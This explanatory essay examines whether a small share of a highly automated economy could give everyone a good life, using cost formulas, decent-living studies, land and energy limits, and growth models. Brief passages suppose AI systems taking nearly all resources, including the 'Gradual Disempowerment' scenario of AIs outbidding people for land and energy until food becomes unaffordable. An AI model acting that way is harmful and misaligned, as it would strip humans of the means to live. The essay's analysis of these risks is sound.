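# The Cheap Utopia Hypothesis: How Small a Share of an Advanced Economy Could Support Many Good Lives

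## What the hypothesis claims

The cheap utopia hypothesis is the claim that, once production is very cheap, a small fraction of all resources would be enough to give very many people good lives. It concerns an advanced economy, where machines do nearly all production and research and output per person is many times today's. Writers who make the claim rarely use the name, which is newer than the idea and seems to have no single originator. The economist John Maynard Keynes had a version of the idea in 1930, writers on "post-scarcity" had others, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it in close to its present form in 2014.

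The hypothesis interests people mostly because it could ease worries about distribution. Suppose machines replace human labour, and a handful of owners, or the machines themselves, end up with nearly everything. If the hypothesis is right, the little that remains could still let everyone else live better than today's rich. Whether they would get even that little is a separate and harder question.

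A good life here means a long, healthy, free and materially rich one, with room for relationships and personal projects. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses the main candidates: pleasure, the satisfaction of preferences, and a list of goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement that count partly independently of how the person feels about them. The life described here would probably do well on all of these accounts, so the hypothesis doesn't require settling which is right. Money can buy medicine and houses, but it can't guarantee freedom, because people are free only if those with power over them leave them alone.

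### The required share

Let N be the number of people, c the cost of a good life for one person for one year, and R everything the economy produces in that year. The share of resources needed to give all N people good lives is then

s0 = N × c / R

As a toy example, suppose the population stays at today's level, c is a generous ten times today's average income, and total output has grown to a million times today's. Today's average income is today's output divided by N, so N × c is ten times today's output. Dividing that by the future output gives an s0 of one part in 100,000, or 0.001%.

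World output in 2023 was about $107 trillion, the figure that *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) uses. Divided among eight billion people, that is a little more than $13,000 each. A good life in the toy case costs ten times that, or upwards of $130,000 a year per person, children included. Providing it for everyone would cost about $1.07 quadrillion a year, ten times world output in 2023. The imagined economy produces $107 quintillion a year, so 99.999% of its output would be left for whoever holds the rest.

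The currency and the price level drop out of the formula. What matters is how fast output grows compared with the bill, and the toy case can absorb some rough treatment on that score:

| What changes | Population | Cost of a good life (× today's average income) | Total output | Required share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (toy case) | today's | 10 | 1,000,000 × today's | 0.001% |
| Much less growth | today's | 10 | 1,000 × today's | 1% |
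| Many more people | 1,000 × today's | 10 | 1,000,000 × today's | 1% |
| Cost rises with the square root of output | today's | 10,000 | 1,000,000 × today's | 1% |
| Cost rises in proportion to output | today's | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 × today's | 1,000% |

Less growth, more people and a partial rise in costs each raise the required share a thousandfold, but only to 1%. In the bottom row, the cost of a good life keeps pace with output, so growth doesn't help. However large the economy becomes, it remains ten times too small to cover the cost, as it is today. Disputing the inputs therefore does little to weaken the hypothesis. A much stronger objection would show that one of the terms in the numerator grows in step with the denominator.

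### Sufficiency and provision

The sufficiency claim is that a very small share of an advanced economy could support many good lives. The required share depends on costs and quantities. The provision claim is that the controller would provide that share. The controller is whoever decides how most resources get used, which could be a person, a group, a state or an AI system.

A small share of an advanced economy could be enough to support many good lives, but the people who control the economy might not provide it, even if doing so would cost them almost nothing. A controller who gives 0% of output gives nothing, however much the economy grows. Conversely, a generous ruler of a poor economy may be willing to give everything and still not have enough.

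The world today produces enough to lift most extremely poor people out of poverty, yet hundreds of millions remain extremely poor. Sahoo and colleagues count people as extremely poor if they live on less than $2.15 a day, adjusted for purchasing power. Extrapolating from household surveys in 34 countries that are home to 76% of the world's poor, they estimate that reducing the global extreme poverty rate to 1% through direct transfers would cost $304 billion a year, or 0.28% of world output.

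The comparison is imperfect. No single controller runs the present world economy, the money would have to come from many governments, and a technically feasible transfer scheme may not be politically feasible. The share in the toy case is also 280 times smaller than 0.28%, and perhaps such a small share would meet less resistance. But a controller who doesn't care at all would not give up any share, however small.

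The poverty figures also show that N × c is a rough estimate. It includes the full cost of a life for every person, as though nobody had anything to begin with. In the countries that Sahoo and colleagues studied, a targeted programme would cost only 19% as much as paying everyone an income at the poverty line. That programme would still cost about four times as much as perfectly aimed transfers, because administrators can't see exactly how poor each household is. For an economy in which human labour earns little or nothing, it is safer to assume the full cost, but c should also include the cost of getting the goods to people.

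Fiction and political theory supply starker cases. *Four futures* (Frase, 2016) combines abundance or scarcity with equality or hierarchy to get four possible successors to capitalism. Abundance with hierarchy is "rentism", in which, as the New Statesman describes it, the material conditions for luxury exist but an elite has monopolised the technologies and patents. In that world, the sufficiency claim is true but the provision claim is false. A cheap utopia would fall into the same category, because the hypothesis allows any degree of hierarchy as long as the minimum standard of living is high. The two worlds might have identical machines and nearly identical distributions of wealth, and differ only in whether the owners give up a small share of their wealth.

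Someone could accept both claims and still deny that the result would be a good future. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, rejects the view that abundance will let everyone get most of what they want and that this is enough. It argues that a rich and well-informed world could still lose much of the value it might have had. Someone can raise this objection while accepting much of the hypothesis, so it needs separate treatment.

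### From Keynes to Bostrom

Keynes first gave his version as a talk to student and other small societies in 1928 and expanded it into a lecture in June 1930, during the Depression. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher a century later. He concluded that "the economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, might by then be solved or nearly solved, provided there were no important wars and no important increase in population.

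The argument depends on a distinction between absolute needs, which we feel whatever our neighbours' situation, and relative needs, which we feel only because satisfying them lifts us above our neighbours. Keynes thought relative needs might be insatiable, since they rise as everyone becomes better off. But he thought people could satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon and would then turn their energies to other things.

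Keynes's forecast is modest when put into the formula. If income per person is eight times its 1930 level, a life at the 1930 average takes one eighth of output, or 12.5%. A life at ten times that average, the standard of the toy case, would take more than all of output. Keynes was claiming that the average person would have enough, not that a small share of output would be enough, and an average doesn't show who gets what. Project Syndicate's 2012 essay *Labor's Paradise Lost* argues that he did not foresee that the well-off would take most of the productivity gains made since the 1980s. His one hint about provision was that it would remain reasonable to pursue wealth for others after it had stopped being reasonable to pursue it for oneself.

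The post-scarcity literature brought back the question of who owns production. "Post-scarcity" usually means that everyone can easily meet their basic needs and many of their wants with little human labour, though most writers allow that some goods stay scarce. Karl Marx, in notebooks of the 1850s, imagined machinery cutting necessary labour to a minimum and freeing people's time for art and science. Murray Bookchin, in his essays of 1971, treated abundance as the basis for a society without hierarchy. Both thought that abundance made a good society possible, but that achieving it required a change in who controlled production. In the terms used here, they accepted something like sufficiency but didn't expect provision from the existing owners.

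Bostrom's 2014 remark assumes a bleaker labour market than Keynes had in mind, one in which machines do the work and human wages collapse. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, reports Bostrom's consolation that if GDP is astronomic, even a minute share of it would be a fortune in absolute terms. Pueyo doubts this because the prices of food and other essentials might rise too. Bostrom's claim is recognisably the cheap utopia hypothesis, but his scenario makes provision matter in a way it had not for Keynes. Workers whose labour is worth something can bargain for a share of what they produce, while people with neither wages nor capital have to rely on somebody's generosity or on a state that will tax.

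A few years later, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) put numbers on the idea in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They imagined an economy in which 5% of GDP would give every human being $40,000 a year, plus futuristic healthcare, entertainment and other marvels. For 7.6 billion people, the income alone costs $304 trillion, so GDP would have to reach about $6 quadrillion. That is 50 to 75 times the 2017 level, depending on whether GDP is measured by purchasing power or at market exchange rates, and would take about six doublings. Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century. At that pace, six doublings would take about two centuries, and the twenty needed in the toy case would take seven, though they expect advanced machine intelligence to speed up growth considerably. Their calculation leaves out the cost of the marvels, which is reasonable only if they cost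 almost nothing to produce.

They also considered a state so rich that spending 0.1% of its GDP on foreign aid could give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life. They argued that whether such a state gave 0.1% or 10% might matter less than whether it gave 0.1% or nothing. They did not predict that the state would give anything. They assumed superintelligence, without arguing that it was likely, and asked what policy should aim for if it came. One of the aims they listed was a guaranteed floor for everyone, which suggests that such a floor may not come about by itself.

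### What has to hold

The hypothesis depends on at least five assumptions. The first three are about sufficiency, the fourth is about what a small share is worth to the people who get it, and the fifth is about provision.

1. The cost of a good life does not rise along with total resources. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* describes how it might: housing could absorb much of even a fantastic fortune, as it does in rich countries now. People may also go on competing for positional goods, whose value depends on having more of them, or better ones, than others have. These answer to Keynes's relative needs. The economist Fred Hirsch argued in 1977 that they make up a growing part of what people want as wealth increases.

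2. The number of people stays bounded. In the toy case a population 100,000 times today's would use up everything. That is absurd for human beings over any short period. It is less absurd for digital minds, meaning minds that run on computer hardware and may have interests that matter morally. Software copies quickly, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that unchecked copying would make claims on transfer payments effectively insatiable. A digital mind would probably also be much cheaper to support than a human, so c would fall for many of the new claimants while N exploded.

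3. A surplus survives competition. The surplus is what remains after the costs of production, defence and competition have been met. With s0 at 0.001%, rivals would have to consume almost the entire economy before the money ran out, which sounds like a comfortable margin. But rivals in an arms race don't stop at a fixed sum; each spends according to what the other spends, and a larger economy gives both of them more to spend.

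4. A small share yields most of what people want. This is true of people with satiable preferences, which a limited amount of resources can almost fully meet. Most of what individuals want for themselves seems to be like this, at least roughly: a second house adds less than the first. Linear preferences are different, because each further unit of resources is worth as much as the last. Someone who wants there to be as many happy people as possible has preferences of this sort, and would regard 0.001% of the resources as 0.001% of what matters.

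5. The controller cares at least a little. How little depends partly on the controller's own preferences. A controller with satiable preferences runs out of things to want and can give away the rest at no real loss. One with linear preferences gives something up with every unit, however many units it has, so only some positive concern for other people could move it to share. Self-interest might produce the same payment, if the people asking had anything to bargain with.

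## What a good life costs, and which costs may not fall

The toy case set c, the yearly cost of one good life, at ten times today's average income without specifying what the money would buy. Nobody has estimated the cost of a utopia, but ecological economists have estimated how much energy, materials and work a merely decent life requires, because they want to know whether everyone could have one without wrecking the climate. Their figures give something like a lower bound for c, and their disagreements help to show what raises it.

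### What decency takes today

*Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) estimates the least energy on which the whole world population could live decently in 2050. It takes a list of material needs that Rao and Min compiled in 2018, sets a sufficient quantity of each, and adds up the energy needed to supply them with the most efficient available technology. Each person gets 15 square metres of living space, 2,000 to 2,150 kilocalories of food and 50 litres of water a day, and four kilograms of new clothes and 5,000 to 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. A household of four shares a fridge-freezer and one laptop, and everyone over ten has a phone. The estimate also includes schools and hospitals.

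All this comes to 15.3 gigajoules (GJ) of final energy per person a year, or about 4,250 kilowatt-hours. Final energy is what reaches users after losses in power stations and refineries. At this level, the world would use over 60% less than it does now, even with a population about 30% larger. Food and travel take roughly 3 GJ each, while housing, health care and hygiene take about 1.5 GJ each.

The model rests on strict assumptions, such as the replacement of every building in the world with a new low-energy one. The total rises to about 24 GJ with more generous consumption, to 26 with less advanced technology, and to about 40 with both. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues add that "bottom-up" models like theirs, which add up a list of items, tend to give totals that are too low, because a modeller is more likely to forget something essential than to count it twice.

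Hickel and Sullivan (2024), in *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?*, used an updated version of these estimates to calculate how much of the world's present capacity decent living would require. They estimated that providing it for 8.5 billion people would take 30% of current world energy use with the best technology, or 44% with good technology that is already widespread. It would also take 29% to 42% of current material use. At the lower estimates, the world could therefore give everyone about three times the decent standard without using more energy or materials than it does now. Hickel and Sullivan did not count labour. They treated energy and materials as a proxy for productive capacity, so their estimates put today's required share in the formula between about 0.3 and 0.45.

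McElroy and O'Neill (2024), in *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all*, did count the labour, and their result was much less encouraging. They cut British household and public spending in 2012 down to a minimum, then used tables of the trade between industries and countries to estimate how many hours of paid work, anywhere in the world, the remaining spending required. Their "good life" scenario follows a budget that British focus groups had agreed was the least anyone should have to live on. This scenario would require a 52.8-hour week if the work were spread over the working-age population, with holidays and ten years out of work for each person.

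Actual British consumption in 2012 took 67.9 hours of labour, 59% of it imported. The world average was 37.3 hours, so giving everyone the British minimum would have taken about 42% more work than the world was doing.

| Estimate | Basket | How goods reach people | Energy per person per year | Working week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millward-Hopkins and colleagues | Decent living | Best available technology everywhere | 15.3 GJ | Not counted |
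| Hickel and Sullivan | Decent living | Best or widespread good technology | 14.7–21.5 GJ | Not counted |
| McElroy and O'Neill, "decent living" | Decent living | British supply chains of 2012 | 89 GJ | 26.4 hours |
| McElroy and O'Neill, "good life" | British social minimum | British supply chains of 2012 | 165 GJ | 52.8 hours |

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the provisioning system, meaning the farms, factories, transport and public services that turn resources into satisfied needs. Hickel and Sullivan assume it is rebuilt around renewable energy, vegetarian diets, flats instead of houses, and far fewer car journeys. McElroy and O'Neill keep Britain's supply chains as they were and assume only that people buy less. Their estimate of the energy needed for nominally the same decent-living basket was about six times Hickel and Sullivan's lower figure. They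 attribute the gap to those supply chains and to indirect needs, such as infrastructure and government, which bottom-up models tend to miss.

The working week nearly doubles between the last two rows because the decent-living basket leaves so much out. It has no beds or cutlery, nine years of schooling, and a one-bedroom-sized home for a family of any size. Its health spending is 18% of what Britain actually spent. When McElroy and O'Neill added only government, public safety, universities, childcare, insurance and the replacement of worn-out capital, the week rose from 26.4 hours to 47.6.

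The two teams are closer on bare decency than their headlines suggest. The basket for bare decency requires a 26.4-hour week, about 70% of the world average for 2012, so it fits within present capacity even with labour counted and British supply chains unchanged, but the British minimum does not. In an older study, *Is it possible for everyone to live a good life* (2018), O'Neill and his colleagues compared over 150 countries and concluded that a good life for all could take two to six times the sustainable level of resource use. That finding looks bleaker still, but it compares resource use with environmental limits, which the world already exceeds, and takes the existing relation between consumption and well-being as given.

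All of these studies measure what a decent life requires, rather than a utopian one. Hickel and Sullivan call the decent standard a floor, though by their estimate more than 80% of the world's people are below it. Even the British budget covers only what focus groups thought was the minimum acceptable standard of living. It totals €1.37 trillion, or a little over €21,000 for each of the roughly 64 million people then living in the UK. The toy case allows more than $130,000 per person, several times as much even after adjusting for inflation. By this standard, ten times today's average income is a generous budget, provided that prices stay the same.

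### What automation does to each cost

In an advanced economy, machines would do the 52.8 hours of work. But labour is only part of what things cost, and not all the other costs would fall.

**Manufactured goods** should become very cheap. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) separates things that an automated economy can reproduce from things it can't. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and robots that can do the physical ones. Computer chips and robots may be expensive at first, but they are then reproducible because machines can make more of them. The price of a washing machine would cover only materials, energy and whatever the owner of the design chooses to charge. The saving is limited, though, because clothes, appliances, furnishings and electronic devices make up only 7% of the British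 good-life budget.

Transport costs fall in the same way. As *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out, the price of a ride has mostly been the driver's wage for the time the journey takes. Without a driver, the passenger pays for the vehicle and the energy.

Energy goes into everything else, so its price sets a minimum for other prices. Pueyo argues that extremely advanced technological knowledge would turn most other shortages into energy shortages, because machines with enough energy could recover minerals scattered in the environment or manufacture substitutes for scarce biological products. He adds that even fusion power would eventually reach a limit, because used energy ends up as heat and warms the planet.

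If eight billion people each used ten times the energy of the British good-life scenario, their waste heat would come to about 0.8 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, a bit under a third of the warming effect that human activity has now. That would be a manageable nuisance. The heat from people's own lavish lives is therefore unlikely to make energy expensive, and competition from the economy's other uses of energy is more likely to.

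Demand for **food** is limited because people can only eat so much. Imas notes in *What will be scarce?* (2026) that about 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, while the share of income spent on food fell. Automation can remove most of the remaining labour, but farming will still need land, water and energy, and it already occupies about a third of the world's land.

**Medicine** has some costs that could fall and others that may not. Many drugs cost almost nothing to make, but Korinek observes that patents can still put life-saving treatments out of reach. Those prices result from a legal choice that a society could change. Diagnosis and advice are information, which machines can copy cheaply. Research is expensive, but a cure found once is available to everybody, so its cost is fixed and does not grow with N. The harder problem is that medical spending has no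 obvious limit. If a good life includes the best known treatment, each discovery may raise c, and people would probably pay a great deal for extra healthy years.

Housing consists of a building and a site. Robots could put up the building for little more than the cost of materials. Homes also need little land. Single-storey homes for eight billion people, at 15 square metres per person, would cover 120,000 square kilometres, less than 0.1% of the world's land. Homes ten times as large would cover less than 1%. People pay so much for sites because they want to live in particular places. Some of that premium would disappear if nobody had to live near a job, but the part that comes from wanting a better address than other people would remain.

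Land is the clearest example of something machines can't make more of, at least on Earth. Food and housing both need it, and the strongest objection to a low c depends on it. Care given by people could also stay expensive, but for a different reason.

### Human care and the cost disease

Services that need human time become more expensive relative to goods as goods become cheaper. The economist William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s, and economists call it the cost disease. Suppose an hour of work can produce either ten chairs or one music lesson, and that both jobs pay the same, since otherwise people would switch. A lesson then costs as much as ten chairs. If better machines let the chair-maker produce a thousand chairs an hour, a lesson costs as much as a thousand chairs, even though the teacher's work hasn't changed.

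Health care, education and care work make up over a quarter of the British good-life budget. If they still took as many hours of human work while everything else became nearly free, they would account for almost all of c.

How far spending would shift towards such services depends on what people want. Coey (2025) considers a version of Baumol's argument with two products, houses and code, in which only coding gets more productive. If people want the two in a fixed ratio, all the labour gradually moves into housing and growth slows towards zero. If they will substitute one for the other, the labour may end up in either sector or be split between them. Imas expects a shift towards services in which people pay partly for the human, such as nursing, teaching, therapy and childcare. He cites an estimate that over 75% of past shifts between sectors happened because, as people grew richer, they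 wanted different things, and that changes in relative prices explain the rest.

Cost disease is milder than its name suggests. A lesson still takes one hour of somebody's time, so anyone who can sell an hour of their own can afford it. In an advanced economy, nearly everyone may be unable to do that. But eight billion people without jobs would have plenty of time to care for one another, and they wouldn't need to buy that care from the controller. If rich owners bid up the price of those hours, the people who supplied them would earn more. Somebody who is frail, with a lot of care to buy and no work to sell, could still lose out, so a society would have to share the care as well as the income.

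Machine substitutes would end the cost disease in any service where people came to prefer them. Korinek thinks that two obstacles, distrust of machines and laws that require a human doctor or judge, will probably fade, while the wish for an authentic human connection may last longer. But a family that insists on a human carer would give up more as machine carers improved. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) adds that services also take up the customer's time, so if the machine version is sufficiently better, the human version isn't worth that time at any price. Many people already prefer a self-driving taxi to one with a driver, and those who are rich enough would not take the human-driven ride even if it were free.

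That argument is convincing for taxis and perhaps for most entertainment. It is less convincing for a dying person who wants somebody to sit with them, because having a human there may be most of what they want. Machines also might not replace human workers even where they could. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reports the view that most jobs are not worth the trouble of automating. If that view is right, many services would still need human hours long after machines could provide them.

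### If rich buyers bid up the essentials

The people who need care can also provide it, but they can't be the source of land, energy and raw materials, and this is the basis of the relative-price objection. Korinek disputes the expectation of some people in Silicon Valley that advanced AI will make everything cheap. He argues that the price of one thing in terms of another is what matters, and that these relative prices can't all fall together. If computers and robots get cheaper relative to land, land gets more expensive relative to them. He thinks the relative prices of housing, energy and food may rise.

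Pueyo raises a version of this objection when he doubts that Bostrom's minute share of GDP would be enough. If growth happens mostly in virtual goods and services, while food production is still limited by the environment and competes with other uses of the same resources, people could starve on that share. He points to the role of biofuels in recent famines, when drivers' demand for fuel competed with poor people's demand for food.

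*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how AI systems could take the place of the drivers. If they can use land and energy more profitably than humans can, they will outbid humans for both, and markets may gradually stop supplying people with goods that take a lot of resources to produce. People might then have plenty of entertainment in virtual worlds but struggle to pay for food.

A small example shows what this does to the required share. Suppose good lives for everyone need 10% of all usable land, and that buyers across the whole economy always spend 10% of total output on the use of land. Renting the people's land then costs 10% of 10% of output, which is 1%, however large output becomes. Let everything else a good life needs cost ten times today's average income, as in the toy case. If a is the fraction of land that people need, b is the fraction of output that goes on land, and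 m is the cost per person of everything else, then

s0 = (N × m / R) + (a × b)

The first term shrinks as the economy grows, and the second doesn't change.

| Total output (× today's) | Land cost per person (× today's average income) | Full cost c (× today's average income) | Required share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 11 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,010 | 1.001% |
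| 1,000,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,010 | 1.000001% |

In the third row, a controller who handed over the toy case's 0.001% would give each person ten times today's average income, but that would be far too little. Even if people spent all of it on land, they could rent only 0.01% of the total, a thousandth of what they need. In the real world, 0.01% of all land is about 15,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Northern Ireland, and it would have to feed eight billion people.

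The objection seriously weakens any claim that the required share keeps falling towards zero, but it does less to weaken the claim that the share is small. Spending on land can't exceed total output, so b can't be more than 1, and the second term can't be larger than a. If people needed a third of the land, the share farming uses now, the land bill could be at most a third of output. That is a lot to ask of a controller, but it doesn't make good lives cost more than the whole economy produces.

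Much depends on whether b rises or falls as the economy grows. It falls if producers can easily replace land with something else, and rises towards 1 if they can't. The historical record is somewhat reassuring. Korinek notes that land was far more valuable, relative to other things, before the Industrial Revolution than it is today, even though output in the advanced countries has since grown about twentyfold. According to Forethought's essay, mining is only 1.2% of American GDP. But this record may be a poor guide, because human labour was the scarce factor throughout that period and the gains went to wages. Once machines can reproduce labour too, land and raw materials will be among the few scarce things left.

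Hickel and Sullivan give examples of the price of essentials rising faster than incomes, using a poverty line that tracks the local price of food, shelter, clothing and fuel. In Indonesia, extreme poverty by this measure rose from 23% in 1985 to 71% in 1998, while GDP per person grew by 66%. The increase is partly due to the end date, because 1998 was the worst year of the Asian financial crisis. In China, extreme poverty averaged 5.6% in the 1980s and peaked at 68% in the 1990s, a decade of fast growth, as the state withdrew the systems that had kept food and housing affordable. Neither country resembles an economy run by machines, but both show that average income can be a bad measure of whether people can afford to live.

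Technology can reduce the amount of land people need. Korinek mentions skyscrapers, which high land prices encouraged. Factories that made food from electricity and simple chemicals would save far more land, because farms take up much more of it than homes do. In the example, cutting the people's needs from 10% of the land to 1% would cut the floor from 1% of output to 0.1%. Some of what people want from land, such as beaches and open country, is harder to fit into less space.

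Korinek also suggests that high prices may eventually drive machines to settle beyond Earth. Machines don't need air or farmland, so they have less reason than people to stay. If settlement multiplied the usable land a thousandfold, and sites elsewhere suited machines as well as sites here, people's share of the usable land would fall from 10% to 0.01%, and the floor would drop to 0.001% of output, where the toy case started. Matter and energy would still be finite, but people would need only a tiny part of them. But prices on Earth could become unbearable long before there was anywhere else to go.

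A third possibility is to keep some land off the market. The controller could reserve enough land and energy for human use, or could supply food and homes directly instead of money. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes a similar proposal, that societies with AGI could move from prices to universal public services that allocate resources by need. People would then be safe from rising prices, but the controller in the example would still give up land that the rest of the economy would pay 1% of output to use. The required share is therefore still 1%, and the temptation to take the land back grows with its price. This makes a promise of land worth more to the recipients than a promise of a fixed sum, but harder for the controller to keep.

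### The cost of living of digital minds

The costs so far are for humans, who need food, floor space and a tolerable climate. Shulman and Bostrom expect many digital minds to need much less. They argue that computer hardware will probably become far cheaper to run than a human brain and body, and that virtual goods cost less than the physical goods that meet the same needs for a human. A digital mind could have a spacious house with a sea view for the price of computing one. It would also be free of disease, ageing, pollution and bad weather, which humans spend a good part of their budgets dealing with.

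To illustrate the moral consequences, they imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, so each digital mind would use 1/120 as much energy as a human. Dividing the 165 GJ of the British good-life scenario by 120 gives each digital mind a continuous supply of about 44 watts, roughly twice what a human brain uses. As far as anyone knows, computers can't yet run a humanlike mind on so little power. In 2018, Pueyo saw the energy demands of existing computers as an obstacle to simulating a brain. The true ratio could be well above or below 120.

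The "year" in the formula also becomes ambiguous, since it could mean a calendar year or a year of experience. Shulman and Bostrom think that, given enough hardware, digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human minds, and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year. Up to a point, doubling a mind's speed would take about twice the hardware. A fast mind might therefore cost more than a human per calendar year but very little per year of experience.

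Cheap digital lives make the sufficiency claim easier to satisfy for digital minds, as long as there are not too many of them, but could make it harder to satisfy for humans. Shulman and Bostrom warn that competition among digital workers could push wages down to the cost of running a machine, which may be less than a human needs to stay alive. The land and energy that support one person could support many digital minds, each of which could be earning money to bid for more land and energy.

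## How large the surplus could be, and what could use it up

The required share depends on total output, R, as much as on the resources needed for a good life. Energy is a better unit than money for measuring R far into the future, because prices in an advanced economy may look nothing like today's. Every physical process uses energy, and physicists know how much the Sun supplies.

### The energy budget

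The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, less than one part in two billion. If each of eight billion people had a continuous supply of 10 kilowatts, including the power used by the farms, factories and hospitals that served them, they would need 8 × 10¹³ watts, or 80 terawatts, in total. Each person would use about 315 gigajoules a year, nearly twice the British good-life scenario and about twenty times the estimates for decent living.

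| Energy supply | Power (watts) | What 80 terawatts would take |
|---|---|---|
| World energy use today | 1.8 × 10¹³ | more than four times the supply |
| Solar panels on all land | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 1 part in 75 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 part in 2,000 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2 parts in 10¹³ |

The figure for land comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026), part of a series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, on how fast an economy run by machines could expand. The design is a thin plastic solar film that robots would roll out over the ground and that would turn about 25% of the sunlight into electricity. In a sunny place, the film would produce about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Eighty terawatts would take two million square kilometres, roughly the area of Mexico.

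This step needs no new science. Nobody yet makes such films at scale, but cells of the same type have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, and ordinary silicon panels would also work, though more slowly. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, but seawater contains far more iodine, and designs without caesium should be possible. Copper would limit growth only after panels had covered most of the land.

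The figure of one part in 2,000 is mainly a benchmark, because most sunlight falls on the sea, clouds reflect some of it, and plants need much of the rest. The realistic ceiling on Earth is closer to the second row of the table, and reaching even that would mean putting solar panels where people live and farm.

To use the Sun's whole output, machines would have to surround it with a swarm of orbiting collectors, an idea the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960. The physics allows it, but nobody has built anything like it, and the machines would have to mine other planets or asteroids and make copies of themselves. People disagree mainly about when this might happen. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that governments neglect the subject because they think very rapid expansion into space is vanishingly unlikely within 10 to 30 years. By contrast, it says that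 advanced AI could bring large-scale settlement perhaps a few years after people see it coming.

The toy case, an economy a million times as large as today's, would use about a hundred times the sunlight that reaches Earth if each unit of output took as much energy as it does now. It would have to use far less energy per unit or expand beyond Earth. An economy that stayed on Earth, covered all the land with solar panels and used energy no more efficiently than we do now could be about 330 times as large as today's. Good lives at ten times today's average income would then take 3% of output, which is more than the 0.001% in the toy case but still a small share.

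### How fast an automated economy could grow

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. He starts from US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what machines and buildings it owns. In his model, he replaces every worker with robots and computing hardware, which the economy can make for itself. He then uses a method devised by John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all these industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made.

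Today's economy grows far more slowly because there is nobody to staff extra factories, so people consume about four fifths of output and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robots remove that limit, and Binder estimates that an automated economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output, and would take closer to two years than one if it gave up fossil fuels. In a case from the series's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times the computing power, yet output still doubles in just over two years.

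These rates apply only once the economy has the right mix of industries. The first doubling would take several years, since today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. After that, at one doubling a year, output would reach the 330-fold ceiling for Earth in eight or nine years and the millionfold increase in the toy case in twenty. Energy use would match the Sun's whole output after about 44 doublings, which would take a thousand years at 3% growth a year.

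Part 4 also estimates a physical limit on the speed of growth. In about ten days, a solar power system built to be light and short-lived could generate as much energy as was used to make it. With factories and delays included, such a system could double in ten days to a month. This limit covers only energy production, and according to the series, robots and chips may well be slower because of their long supply chains.

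Most economists expect much less. Part 1 acknowledges that they predict AI will add a few percentage points to growth at best. Binder answers that such forecasts amount to predicting that full automation won't happen. That seems right, but it also means that his own figures don't show how likely full automation is. Readers of Part 1 raised a more specific doubt about advanced chips, which come from a very complex industry with long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but he acknowledged that his tables might not show a bottleneck within a larger sector.

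The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) doubted that growth could stay at 30% a year, arguing that adding machines brings diminishing returns, that new ideas are getting harder to find, and that somebody has to want the goods. The point about ideas does little to weaken Binder's calculation, which assumes no new technology. Diminishing returns matter most where land and minerals run short, but Part 1 finds that more expensive metal mining would barely slow growth.

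The objection about demand is harder to dismiss. Owners who already have everything they want have little reason to double their factories again. One reader of Part 1 asked who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that the owners might be in an arms race, or might want to remake the world to fit an ideology, and that neither has any limit on the resources it could use. This is a good explanation of why R might keep growing, but it is worrying for the cheap utopia hypothesis, because an economy that grows to supply an arms race could have an enormous R and no surplus.

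### Burning the cosmic commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) models the most extreme version of this problem, in which a wave of colonists spreads from star to star. They send out "seeds", small craft that land at a new star, build up an economy there and launch more seeds. Hanson assumes that whoever reaches a star first gets it, because he thinks property rights in unclaimed stars would be very hard to enforce against craft moving at a good fraction of the speed of light. He also assumes that the colonists' values vary, colonies make their own decisions, and the process lasts a long time.

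Let x be the distance from one colony to the next, T the time from one landing to the next, and G the average number of new colonies that each colony founds. The colonists at the front are those who choose the highest average speed, x / T, that keeps G at 1 or more. If G were above 1, some of them could found fewer colonies to go faster, and their descendants would take over the front. Competition therefore pushes G down to 1. Even if a colony launches a trillion seeds, on average only one survives to found another colony.

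Colonists who spend part of their resources on comfortable lives launch fewer or slower seeds and fall behind the leading colonists. Those who fall behind by bad luck still have their ancestors' preferences, so they use whatever is left to try to catch up. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy fuel and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He thought this pattern might explain why nearby stars look unused. Astronomers had checked 230 Sun-like stars and found that nothing was intercepting as much as 1% of any star's light.

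The model mainly describes the edge of the wave. On a mailing list that year, Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between competing regions, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to find out.

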